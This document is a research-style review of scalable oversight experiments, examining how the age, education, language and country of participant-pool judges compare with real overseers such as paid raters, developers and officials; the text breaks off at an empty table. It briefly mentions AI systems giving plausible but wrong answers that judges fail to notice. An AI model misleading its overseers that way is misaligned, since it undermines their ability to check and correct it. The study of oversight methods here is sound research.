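# Who Stands In for Human Overseers: Age, Education, Language and Country in the Participant Pools of AI Oversight Studies

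## Oversight experiments and the people who take part in them

Scalable oversight is the study of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Researchers test these methods by asking people to judge a model's answers with some form of help and counting how often they are right. Most participants come from online platforms that pay the public to take part in studies. People who supervise AI systems at work may differ from these participants in age, education, language and country, and any such differences affect how well the results apply outside the experiment.

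An overseer is a person who checks, rates, approves or corrects an AI system's output in real work or use. A judge is a participant who plays the overseer's role in an experiment. The protocol is the procedure being tested, for example a chat with an AI assistant.

Developers already depend on human judgement to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. The method assumes that annotators can tell a good response from a bad one. Irving and Askell (2019) warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that more advanced systems may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways people do not notice. A system could do this without intending to deceive, since one trained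 on human ratings may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highly.

### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Testing a remedy is difficult because the experimenter has to know whether the judges got the answer right, while the remedy is meant for situations in which nobody can check the model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described a way around this problem called sandwiching, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts assess how well they did. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical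 training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. If the non-experts fail, the researchers revise the method and try again. They are looking for a method that works at the first attempt, because with a future system there may be no expert to catch the mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in their own experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and a key of independently established correct answers replaced the experts. The multiple-choice questions came from two existing collections. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each. QuALITY's questions are intended for adults who are fluent in English and have been to college,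 so using them limits who is suited to be a judge even before recruitment begins.

In one of the published sessions, a judge uses the assistant to answer a multiple-choice question about property law. A widower sells farmland to a development company, and the deed says that anyone who later subdivides the land must keep to lots of at least two acres with single-family houses. The judge has to decide whether that restriction is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The judge first pastes in the story without the four options and asks what the restriction is an example of. The assistant answers that it is a restrictive covenant, which is not on the list, and asking for synonyms does not help. The judge clears the conversation, asks for definitions of three of the terms one by one, and then asks which of them a limit on lot size and house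 type would be. The assistant replies that it would be a negative covenant. The judge checks what an easement is, clears the conversation again, and pastes in the whole story with all four options. The assistant gives the same answer, and the judge picks it, which is the correct answer.

Someone who had taken a course in property law would have needed none of this. A judge without that background can only check whether the model's answers are consistent, which can mislead. In another session, about a 1939 experiment on styles of leadership, the judge again questioned the assistant in fresh conversations. The assistant confidently denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work, and the judge chose democratic leadership, but the answer key listed authoritarian. Judges' prior knowledge matters so much to the design that Bowman and colleagues left out one participant in each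 group of five for doing too well without help, and they acknowledged that this introduced a selection effect.

Chat is the simplest protocol. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is correct. In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and responds to the judge's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) argues that everyday use looks more like consultancy than debate, because the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

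### Where the judges come from

These experiments can need many people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each participant evaluate only one debate, so that an earlier debate could not influence their judgement. This design required a new person for every data point, and they used 507. Training advanced systems on human judgement could require far more. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions.

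Recruitment platforms make large studies affordable. A platform's participant pool is the set of people registered with it, and researchers narrow the pool with screeners, which are filters on who may enter a study. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, recruited through the platform Prolific and screened for fluency in English and a 100% approval rate on the platform. They paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Base pay for the 400 completed sessions came to $1,800, excluding any platform fees. Bowman and colleagues outsourced more of the work, leaving the qualification, training and payment of their participants to Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

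Recruiting without a platform is laborious. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study in which people guessed which of two documents a human had written, recruited judges over three weeks through Reddit advertisements, LinkedIn posts, Instagram and messages to roughly 300 WhatsApp contacts. The Reddit advertisements alone appeared 32,000 times. In total, 251 people submitted at least one evaluation. Every channel carried the same survey link, so the author could not tell which channel each participant came from.

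Both routes produce a convenience sample, made up of whoever is easiest to reach. The alternative is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from the target population (the people a finding is meant to hold for), so that each person has a known chance of selection. Election pollsters can at least define their population, but it is hard to see where oversight researchers would get a list of everyone who checks AI output.

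A convenience sample may differ from the pool it is drawn from, because members choose which studies to enter and researchers then choose among those members. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people and shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent responses and for demographic balance. Of these, 68 completed consultancy sessions, and the researchers picked 51 of the 68 to judge debates, favouring thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. Picking judges this way is sensible for testing what careful people can do with a protocol, but much less so for predicting how a typical user would perform.

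### WEIRD samples

Psychologists faced the problem of unrepresentative samples long before AI researchers did, because undergraduates were convenient to recruit. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) described research participants as WEIRD because they come overwhelmingly from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited a count of papers in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68% of the participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

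A narrow sample is a problem if responses differ between populations. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies in domains from visual perception to fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning. They concluded that results vary substantially between populations and that WEIRD participants are often at the extreme. Even susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal, differed between societies when researchers measured it in the 1960s. The review also compared university-educated Americans with other Americans, so its argument applies within a single country too. Henrich and colleagues allow that generalising from a narrow sample can be justified when there is good evidence that a trait varies little across populations, or when the sample sits near the middle of the human range.

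Some of the reported differences between societies may arise simply because participants understand the experiment differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010) raised this possibility for economic games in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, while agreeing that the imbalance in recruitment does harm. In an oversight study, judges in one country might treat a debate as a search for the truth while judges in another treat it as a contest of eloquence. Their verdicts would then differ, though clearer instructions might close the gap.

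The WEIRD label also combines five traits that don't always occur together. A pool can be highly educated but not Western, or Western but not rich. Calling a sample WEIRD is therefore a poor substitute for measuring those traits, particularly when the sample comes from a platform with members in many countries rather than a university class in one country.

### Real in the sample, true of other people

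Readers of an experiment can separately question whether its effect is real among the people who took part (internal validity) and whether it would also appear among other people, in other places or on other tasks (external validity).

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 400 judges, half to debate and half to consultancy, and the debate group gives more correct answers. Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, schooling and everything else, so the protocol probably caused the difference. This reasoning holds even if the 400 judges are unrepresentative of the wider population. But if none of them is over 50, the result provides no direct evidence about older people. Recruiting another 4,000 judges from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but would not add anyone over 50. A small p-value does not help either, because it only indicates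 that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large between the two groups.

Skew, a difference in make-up between the sample and the target population, does not necessarily distort a finding. A protocol that helps everyone equally will show the same benefit in any sample. Researchers need evidence to tell whether a given protocol does this, and random assignment alone does not provide it.

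### Irving and Askell on the choice of judges

The most direct early treatment of who should judge is a 2019 essay by Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI. Language models could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge. They worried most about the judge. Debate will help a judge who can follow arguments they could not have thought of and who gives up a bias once somebody exposes it. It may hurt a judge who welcomes arguments that confirm a bias, because debaters who want to win will supply them. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate works only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, though they presented this as an intuition and noted that the threshold might differ widely from question to question. If they are even roughly right, the choice of judges determines whether debate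 works, and a protocol that works in a study with able judges could fail with weaker ones.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asks how well a person picked at random and given no training would do as a judge, and whether researchers could tell good judges from bad. Researchers could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. The paper sees no guarantee that a good filter for judges exists, and warns that any filter needs scrutiny in case it biases the selection. Its model is the superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Subject knowledge might not distinguish them, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

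They reasoned that most social science tries to understand people in their everyday lives, whereas alignment research is closer to engineering and its researchers may intervene. They can train judges who need it and remove people who give poor data, within limits. The argument is convincing for a developer who hires annotators and can pick and train them. It does not apply well to oversight at work, where employers usually choose staff for other reasons and the person approving an AI system's output may never have passed a test of judging ability.

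Irving and Askell acknowledged that they were asking a lot of their results to carry over, mainly from human debaters to future AI debaters and from simple tasks to hard ones. They hoped that relative results ("debate structure A is reliably better than structure B") would carry over better than absolute accuracy. That is plausible, but rankings can also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which used AI models as judges, reports that its method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but fell behind it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. Those figures come from one pair of models and provide little direct evidence about people, but they show that which protocol performs better can change with the judge.

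The essay gives much less attention to whether a protocol that works with judges from one population would work with judges from another. Its claim that "The algorithms may change; humans will not" is about change over time, whereas Henrich and colleagues described variation between people living at the same time. Irving and Askell do address cultural differences when discussing values. They expected disagreements to persist across individuals and cultures even after careful reflection, and observed that the correct move in a trust game, such as how much money to return to an investor, may depend on the players' community customs.

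In the land-deed session, property law determines the correct answer, so the judge can be wrong. When annotators rate which of two replies is kinder or more appropriate, there may be no correct answer to score them against, and the model learns to match their ratings. Zhang and colleagues treat the person as a checker who may make mistakes, and contrast this with formal analyses of debate in which human judgements define what is correct. Where they do, replacing the judges with people of another age or country may change the standard itself.

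Anyone who designs an oversight experiment, or decides how far to trust one, therefore has to consider whether the finding holds for the people who really oversee AI systems, and whose judgement the experiment uses as the standard.

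## Who the real overseers are

The first step in designing an oversight study is to name the target population. "People who supervise AI" is too broad, because it covers both a contractor who ranks chatbot replies at home and a caseworker who checks an automated benefits decision, and a sample that resembles one may not resemble the other. Researchers can work out whom to recruit from a specific claim such as "debate helps university tutors notice wrong explanations from a learning assistant", but not from "debate helps humans oversee AI".

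Four groups do much of the work of overseeing AI: paid raters whose judgements train models, software developers who review the work of coding agents, professionals and officials assigned to check AI decisions, and AI laboratory staff who judge frontier models (the most capable models of their time). The groups can overlap. For example, a lawyer who approves AI-drafted contracts may also be paid to rate a model's legal answers.

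### Paid raters

The most detailed figures on raters are four years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of the 19 who replied, 14 were under 35 and one was 55 or older. Seventeen had a degree, including seven with a master's, and none had a doctorate. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

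These raters were young and educated, but most did not come from Western countries. The figures are uncertain because only about half of the contractors replied, and with 19 replies, each person moves a percentage by about five points. In the original table, 53% of respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers have published about six families of models, describes them as based in Southeast Asia, but the table does not show where the raters lived.

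An automatic classifier classified about 96% of the InstructGPT dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher. Some raters may therefore have been judging text in a second language, but the published survey results do not include the raters' first languages.

OpenAI also selected raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. The researchers marked prompts and answers for sensitive content, ranked answers by quality, and compared applicants' choices with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They also scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. For legal reasons, they could not hire on demographic criteria. Matching these raters on age and nationality would therefore not be enough to reproduce the group, because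 an applicant who often disagreed with the researchers would probably not have been hired.

Raters on other projects had a different profile. For earlier OpenAI work on summarising text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports a survey of 21 labellers. Their nationalities varied, and White and American labellers were the most common. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were all based in the United States, according to *Decoding Alignment*. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a bachelor's or master's degree. Anthropic recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and favoured the most prolific workers but did not filter them by agreement. Two companies training similar assistants in the same year relied on quite different people, so a study meant to apply to "RLHF raters" should specify which ones.

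Later documentation gives much less detail. *Decoding Alignment* lists no rater demographics for newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, or for Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish how many people made them. For Claude 3, Anthropic said only that it works with several data-work platforms, which engage and manage the workers.

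News coverage fills part of the gap and points to a growing demand for credentials. Mercor, a start-up that supplies experts to AI companies, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It looks for astronomers, psychologists, lawyers and poets, and a dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says its network includes more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. All of these numbers come from Mercor itself, which has an interest in appearing large and selective.

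According to Dagens PS, the experts write clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. Unlike the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment, they can therefore check the model unaided, at least for now. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve within two years, but when he enters them into the latest ChatGPT, he gets the answer in half an hour.

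Less specialised work also continues. One Mercor contractor interviewed by Mint, a 30-year-old in Houston who had studied video editing, writes captions for clips and rates generated videos. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and work for licensed professionals pays $75 to $200, according to data compiled by Mercor and cited by Dagens PS. A study of how raters perform would need to specify which of these jobs it covers, since the people doing them probably have very different schooling.

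Surge AI, which Bowman and colleagues used for their sandwiching experiment, also provides training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS. Judges from such a company may resemble working raters more than a general sample of the public would, but they may still differ from the raters on any particular project.

Where people do rating work today is harder to establish, because none of these reports breaks the workforce down by country, age or first language. Dagens PS mentions a company recruiting people to label data in Swedish, so the work is not confined to English. Applicants to the expert platforms face a video interview with an AI avatar that measures pacing and enunciation as well as the content of their answers, according to bianet. This could disadvantage people who are not speaking their first language, though bianet gives no acceptance rates by language.

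### Developers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent plans a change to a piece of software, uses tools and carries out the change largely on its own. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who use such agents professionally. Fifteen were in the United States, one was in India and one was in Brazil. Fifteen of the 17 were men. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and eleven of those had more than ten. The published participant table does not include age, education or first language. The participants' long experience makes it unlikely that most were in their early twenties, but we can't infer more than that.

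Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. Developers at other companies hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between firms. The researchers sought heavy users at well-resourced companies and accepted only people who used agents at least weekly. They expect less experienced developers to find oversight harder.

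Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits before an agent starts a task, such as listing things it must never delete. They draft a plan with the agent and break the job into small pieces. They can watch the agent work, though most rarely did, perhaps because small pieces finish quickly. Finally, they review the result. A judge in a typical debate study does only something like this review, so even professional developers serving as judges would be doing a narrower job than they do at work.

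They varied widely in how carefully they reviewed the agents' work. One engineer read and approved every line, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some checked the agent's plan instead of everything it had done. One manager gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. The judge in the land-deed session did something similar, asking the assistant the same question again in a fresh conversation.

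Experienced programmers were not always experts in the task. One engineer with more than ten years' experience had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit". His position was close to that of a sandwiching participant. A study aimed at developers should therefore record whether the judges know the code's language, as well as how long they have been programming.

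### Professionals and officials assigned to check AI decisions

Some people oversee AI because an employer or a law gives them the task. They are usually experts in the subject, who can tell whether an output is right, or specialists trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). They might oversee AI used in medical diagnosis, court decisions or asylum cases.

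The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies an age, a degree or a first language for overseers.

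An amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Some of the people who will oversee these systems may not be in those roles yet, which makes the population difficult to sample.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany who were assigned to oversee an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Besides their usual teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops in English and gave the tutors four questionnaires over three months.

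The eight tutors were between 20 and 43 years old, with a mean age of just under 25, or about 22 without the 43-year-old. Seven were men, and all were advanced students in computing-related fields. They had the expertise to teach the course, but on average rated their understanding of language models at only 3.25 out of 5.

By the Act's wording, the tutors had competence in the subject but limited authority over the system. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before exposing students to any changes, so the researchers used the feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether it made a difference. Faas and colleagues then added a filter for choosing conversations, which made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples, which gave the tutors a sense of community, but the tutors still doubted their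 impact. Judges who complete one 15-minute session for a bonus do not face months of such work, which may affect vigilance, even if they match the tutors in age and education.

In the earlier workshops, Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience, aged 20 to 32, to check an AI system's marking of student tests as an exercise rather than as assigned work. The participants ranged from computer science undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher in psychology. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient. Three of the four groups worked in German, so recruiting only fluent English speakers could exclude people who oversee AI in another language.

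Both studies took place at universities, and neither included a doctor, a judge or a government official. The tutors are real overseers, but their average age is a poor guide to the age of overseers in professions that people enter only after long training.

### Laboratory staff who judge frontier models

Staff at AI companies judge models directly and set the standard for other people's judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers used the same labelling interface as the contractors and screened applicants by comparing the applicants' labels with their own. Meta had content managers review annotations for Llama 2 before approving them, according to *Decoding Alignment*. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council helps review and evaluate Gemini models.

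These accounts describe roles but give no breakdown of the staff by age, education, language or country. On some teams, most staff may hold research degrees and work in English, but a company such as Alibaba may well have a different mix from OpenAI, and staff who write rating guidelines may have a different background from those who train the models. OpenAI acknowledged a narrower problem of this kind with GPT-4, writing that its way of sourcing researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

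A laboratory can test a protocol on its own staff to find out whether it helps them. Outside researchers usually can't, and they cannot show that a sample from a participant pool resembles the laboratory's staff without a profile of that staff.

### Too educated for one group, not educated enough for another

Suppose a researcher recruits 400 judges from a participant pool, all with a bachelor's degree and nothing higher. These judges have too little education to represent the doctors and lawyers in Mercor's network, and probably too much to represent Anthropic's raters in 2022, since the sample leaves out anyone without a degree. Adding judges who never went to university would make the sample more like Anthropic's raters but less like Mercor's experts, so no single correction for education would make it represent both groups.

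Education level can also mislead when knowledge of the subject matters more. The undergraduates who checked AI marking in the German workshops had less formal education than the 400 graduates would have, but they had experience of grading the programming course. Most of the graduates would probably be unable to mark the test, so they would be poor stand-ins for those undergraduates.

In the table below, "unknown" means that none of the studies or news reports named above gives the figure, though a company or a wider survey may have it.

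| Overseers | Age | Education | Language | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | OpenAI, 2022: 14 of 19 under 35. Anthropic, 2022: about 80% aged 45 or younger. Today: unknown | OpenAI, 2022: 17 of 19 had a degree. Anthropic, 2022: over 70% had a bachelor's or master's. Today: many credentialed experts, but overall shares unknown | OpenAI, 2022: material almost all in English. First languages: unknown | OpenAI, 2022: Filipino, Bangladeshi and American the largest nationalities; residence unknown. Anthropic, 2022: all in the United States. Today: unknown |
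| Developers supervising coding agents | Unknown | Unknown; 13 of 17 interviewees had at least seven years of programming experience | Unknown | 15 of 17 interviewees in the United States. Wider group: unknown |
| Professionals and officials assigned to check AI | Eight tutors: 20 to 43, mean about 25. Wider group: unknown | Eight tutors: advanced students. Wider group: unknown | Eight tutors: research workshops in English; first languages unknown. Wider group: unknown | Eight tutors: Germany. Wider group: unknown |
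| Laboratory staff judging frontier models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

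## How platform pools differ from the people they stand for

Several stages determine who takes a study on a platform, and each can change the mix of age, education, language and country. The company decides which countries to admit. Some residents of those countries hear about the platform and pass its checks, some of them stay active, and some of the active members take a given study before it fills up.

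### Which countries a platform admits

Prolific only accepts participants who live in certain countries. The March 2026 version of its help page for researchers lists 37. All but Brazil, Croatia and South Africa belong to the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The OECD members missing from the list are Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica. According to its *Participant FAQs*, Prolific cannot confidently verify identity documents from some countries.

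Egypt, India and Kenya are not on the list either, but Prolific has members in all three. In *What's New*, Laad (2025) announced in October 2025 that Prolific had taken on just over a thousand people from eight countries in Asia and North Africa, including India and Egypt, so both had opened by then. Kenya may have been one of the 16 new countries that Prolific (2024) counted, but did not name, in its review of 2024. It had certainly opened by May 2026, when *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reported eight Prolific participants living in Kenya, as many as in the United States.

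The help pages are also inconsistent with each other. As of April 2026, the version for participants omits South Africa, although Prolific's *What's New* listed it in 2024 as one of 14 countries with at least 1,000 members each. Researchers who need participants from a particular country should check Prolific's audience tool, which counts current members, before relying on a published list.

Opening a platform to a new country may bring in few people. The eight countries in Laad's announcement together supplied little more than 1,000 new people. By contrast, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, counted 101,954 active members in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. In spring 2026, Prolific claimed over 290,000 members active in the previous 90 days. If both counts define "active"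 similarly, these three mainly English-speaking countries account for about 58% of the pool, and the United States alone for about 35%.

These shares may change. Prolific's Brazilian membership grew more than sixfold in the first months of 2026, and *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026) announced five new countries for the platform, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Published samples can look more international than the admission rules seem to allow. For example, the participants in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) came from 45 countries. People from an unsupported country may join if they live in a supported one, so a study that counts countries by nationality or birthplace will usually report more of them than one that counts by residence.

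### How people join and who stays

Most members hear about Prolific by word of mouth, including on social media. When the company started in 2014, it also handed out flyers on university campuses, and until March 2019 it paid members small sums for referring people they knew. Friends tend to be similar in age and schooling, so a pool that began partly on campuses may have kept attracting young, educated people. This could plausibly explain the education skew described below, but testing it would require data on how each member found Prolific.

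According to Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*, the platform invites people from its waitlist based on the demographics and kinds of expertise researchers want, so some get in within hours and others wait for months. The pool therefore partly reflects what earlier researchers asked for. If they mostly wanted fluent English speakers in the United States, the system would favour more of them, but it could also bring in older people without degrees if enough researchers requested them.

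Applicants then face more than 50 identity and behaviour checks, and 55% pass (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*). The checks include attention and comprehension tests, which remove bots and careless respondents but may also remove some people who read slowly or are working in a second language. Employers might well have such people checking AI output.

Connect, a rival platform run by CloudResearch, recruits through targeted online advertisements, and many members hear about it from family, friends, message boards or YouTube videos. CloudResearch's *Connect for Researchers* advertises behavioural screening and AI-content detection at sign-up and in every study.

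### From the pool to a single sample

The survey by Sehgal and colleagues shows how much a sample can differ from its pool. On 28 July 2026, they recruited 2,500 Prolific members in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada without demographic quotas or a minimum approval rate. British members made up about 32% of the active pool in those three countries but 71% of the sample, while Americans made up 61% of the pool and 24% of the sample. The time of launch may be one reason, since a study that opens in the British morning can fill up while most Americans are asleep.

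Within each country, the sample differed only modestly from the pool on most demographic traits. It differed more in experience, because members with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three countries. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to share their data. These people made 712,930 submissions in just over three years, or about 1,750 each. Someone with that much practice has probably seen many attention checks and experimental tricks, unlike a caseworker who has never taken part in a study.

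They also know AI systems well. About 63% of the 2,500 people surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. In an oversight experiment, a judge might therefore consult a chatbot that is not part of the protocol. Among the 408 weekly users, 68% had used ChatGPT for help with a study at least once, but ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of their submissions.

Researchers then apply their own screeners. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* required participants to be at least 21 and fluent in English, with a high-school education, an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 50 earlier studies. A minimum number of earlier studies excludes newcomers, and probably a larger share of members in countries where Prolific has only recently opened or grown.

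A strict approval-rate screener may exclude experienced members for one old mistake or one researcher's unfair decision. Liu and colleagues required a 100% approval rate for their debate experiment. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers approved 99.7% of submissions made without AI help. If every submission carried the same independent 0.3% risk of rejection, a member with 100 submissions would have about a 74% chance of a perfect record, while a member with 1,000 would have about a 5% chance. The real effect is probably smaller, because rejections are likely to cluster among careless members and the platform may round the rate.

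Equipment requirements narrow the pool further. Since April 2026, Prolific has shown studies that need a camera, a microphone or a software download only to members who have said they are interested in such studies. Judges in a spoken debate would therefore come from a smaller group than judges who read a transcript. The spoken study would miss people who are uneasy about installing software or appearing on camera, and they may differ from other members in age or trust in technology.

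### Prolific, Connect and Mechanical Turk in 2026

The ages of Prolific participants vary widely between studies. Participants in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* had a median age of 27, and the oldest was 66. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey of 109 English-fluent participants, 46% were under 35 and 12% were 55 or older. But in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), which recruited only in the United States between April and August 2025, 47% were over 45, and the largest age group was 56 to 65 (28%). Age quotas can produce a sample like that, so it shows that older Americans are available on Prolific, but not that they are typical of its members.

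Whether platform participants are young needs checking study by study, but both of these samples were highly educated. About two thirds of the participants in the American study had a degree, counting two-year associate degrees, and fewer than 1% had not finished high school. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, secondary school was the highest level of education for only 4.6% of participants.

The country mix also varies. The United Kingdom and the United States each supplied just over a quarter of the participants in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, followed by South Africa with 8% and Poland with 7%. *SCOOTER* (2025), which used Prolific members to evaluate altered images, found that South Africans were overrepresented and that there were few citizens of Asian countries. It also lists the traits that researchers could export with their data in June 2025, which included age, sex, country,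 languages, and student and employment status, but not education. Prolific lets researchers screen participants by education, but those who don't ask about it may have nothing to report.

CloudResearch accepts only adults in the United States on Connect. It hopes to expand abroad but had not done so by April 2026. Connect therefore cannot supply judges who live in the Philippines or Germany, although some of the overseers described earlier come from or work in those countries. It may be more useful for finding developers. The *Connect White Paper* lists programming proficiency among the more than 120 traits that researchers can filter on. The overall age and education of Connect's members are unknown. CloudResearch offers samples matched to the census, but these reveal little about the whole pool.

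Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and permanently closed the service on 30 September, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that companies used to label data and have people review AI output. Some Mechanical Turk workers may therefore have been real overseers as well as research participants. Their demographics still matter for interpreting older experiments and the preferences of Anthropic's 2022 raters, but researchers can no longer draw a new sample from the platform to check an old result.

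### What a "representative sample" matches

Prolific sells samples that it calls representative, but only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and only with at least 300 participants. The standard version matches census proportions for each combination of age, sex and ethnicity. Researchers can replace ethnicity with political affiliation or with the region where participants live.

None of these versions matches education, first language or experience with AI. Prolific plans to add education and socio-economic status, but for now a sample can have the right number of women aged 35 to 44 even if nearly all of them went to university. Everyone in the sample also belongs to Prolific, so people who would never join a research platform are left out.

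Even the match on age is coarse, because the oldest band is 55 and over. A sample could fill it with people in their late fifties and include nobody over 70. If a rare combination of demographic traits occurs in 0.2% of the population, its proportional share of a 300-person sample is 0.6 of a person, so Prolific includes one person, whose answers represent the whole group.

"Representative" also means representative of a country's adult population. A sample that perfectly matched American adults would still poorly represent the developers or statistics tutors described earlier, though it would suit a claim about what ordinary users notice when they check a chatbot's answer.

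### Privacy questions compared with a Pew survey

Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, tested how well platform answers match those of the American public. In February 2022, they put 30 questions about online privacy and security to three samples of 800 people in the United States. One came from Mechanical Turk, one from Prolific's representative option and one from Prolific with equal numbers of men and women. They compared the answers with those of 4,272 adults whom the Pew Research Center had asked the same questions in June 2019. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and lends tablets to people without internet access, so its panel is a much better benchmark than another opt-in website.

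According to Pew's weighted figures, 38% of American adults have a high-school education or less. The share was 13% in both Prolific samples and 8% in the Mechanical Turk sample. College graduates made up 30% of the public, 53% of the representative Prolific sample and 66% of the Mechanical Turk sample. The representative option brought the age distribution much closer to the public's but still underrepresented people aged 65 and over, who made up 20% of the public, 12% of the representative sample and 2% of the gender-balanced Prolific sample.

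Tang and colleagues measured how far the answers differed using total variation distance. They took the absolute difference between the two groups' shares for each possible answer, added up these differences and halved the total. On one knowledge question, 62.6% of the Pew respondents were right, 9.3% were wrong and 28.2% were unsure, compared with 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6% of the gender-balanced Prolific sample. The differences are 24.0, 6.5 and 17.6 points, which add up to 48.1, so the distance is about 0.24. This means that about 24% of one group would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

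The table gives the average distance from the Pew answers for each kind of question, before any reweighting.

| Kind of question | Example | Mechanical Turk | Prolific, representative | Prolific, gender-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
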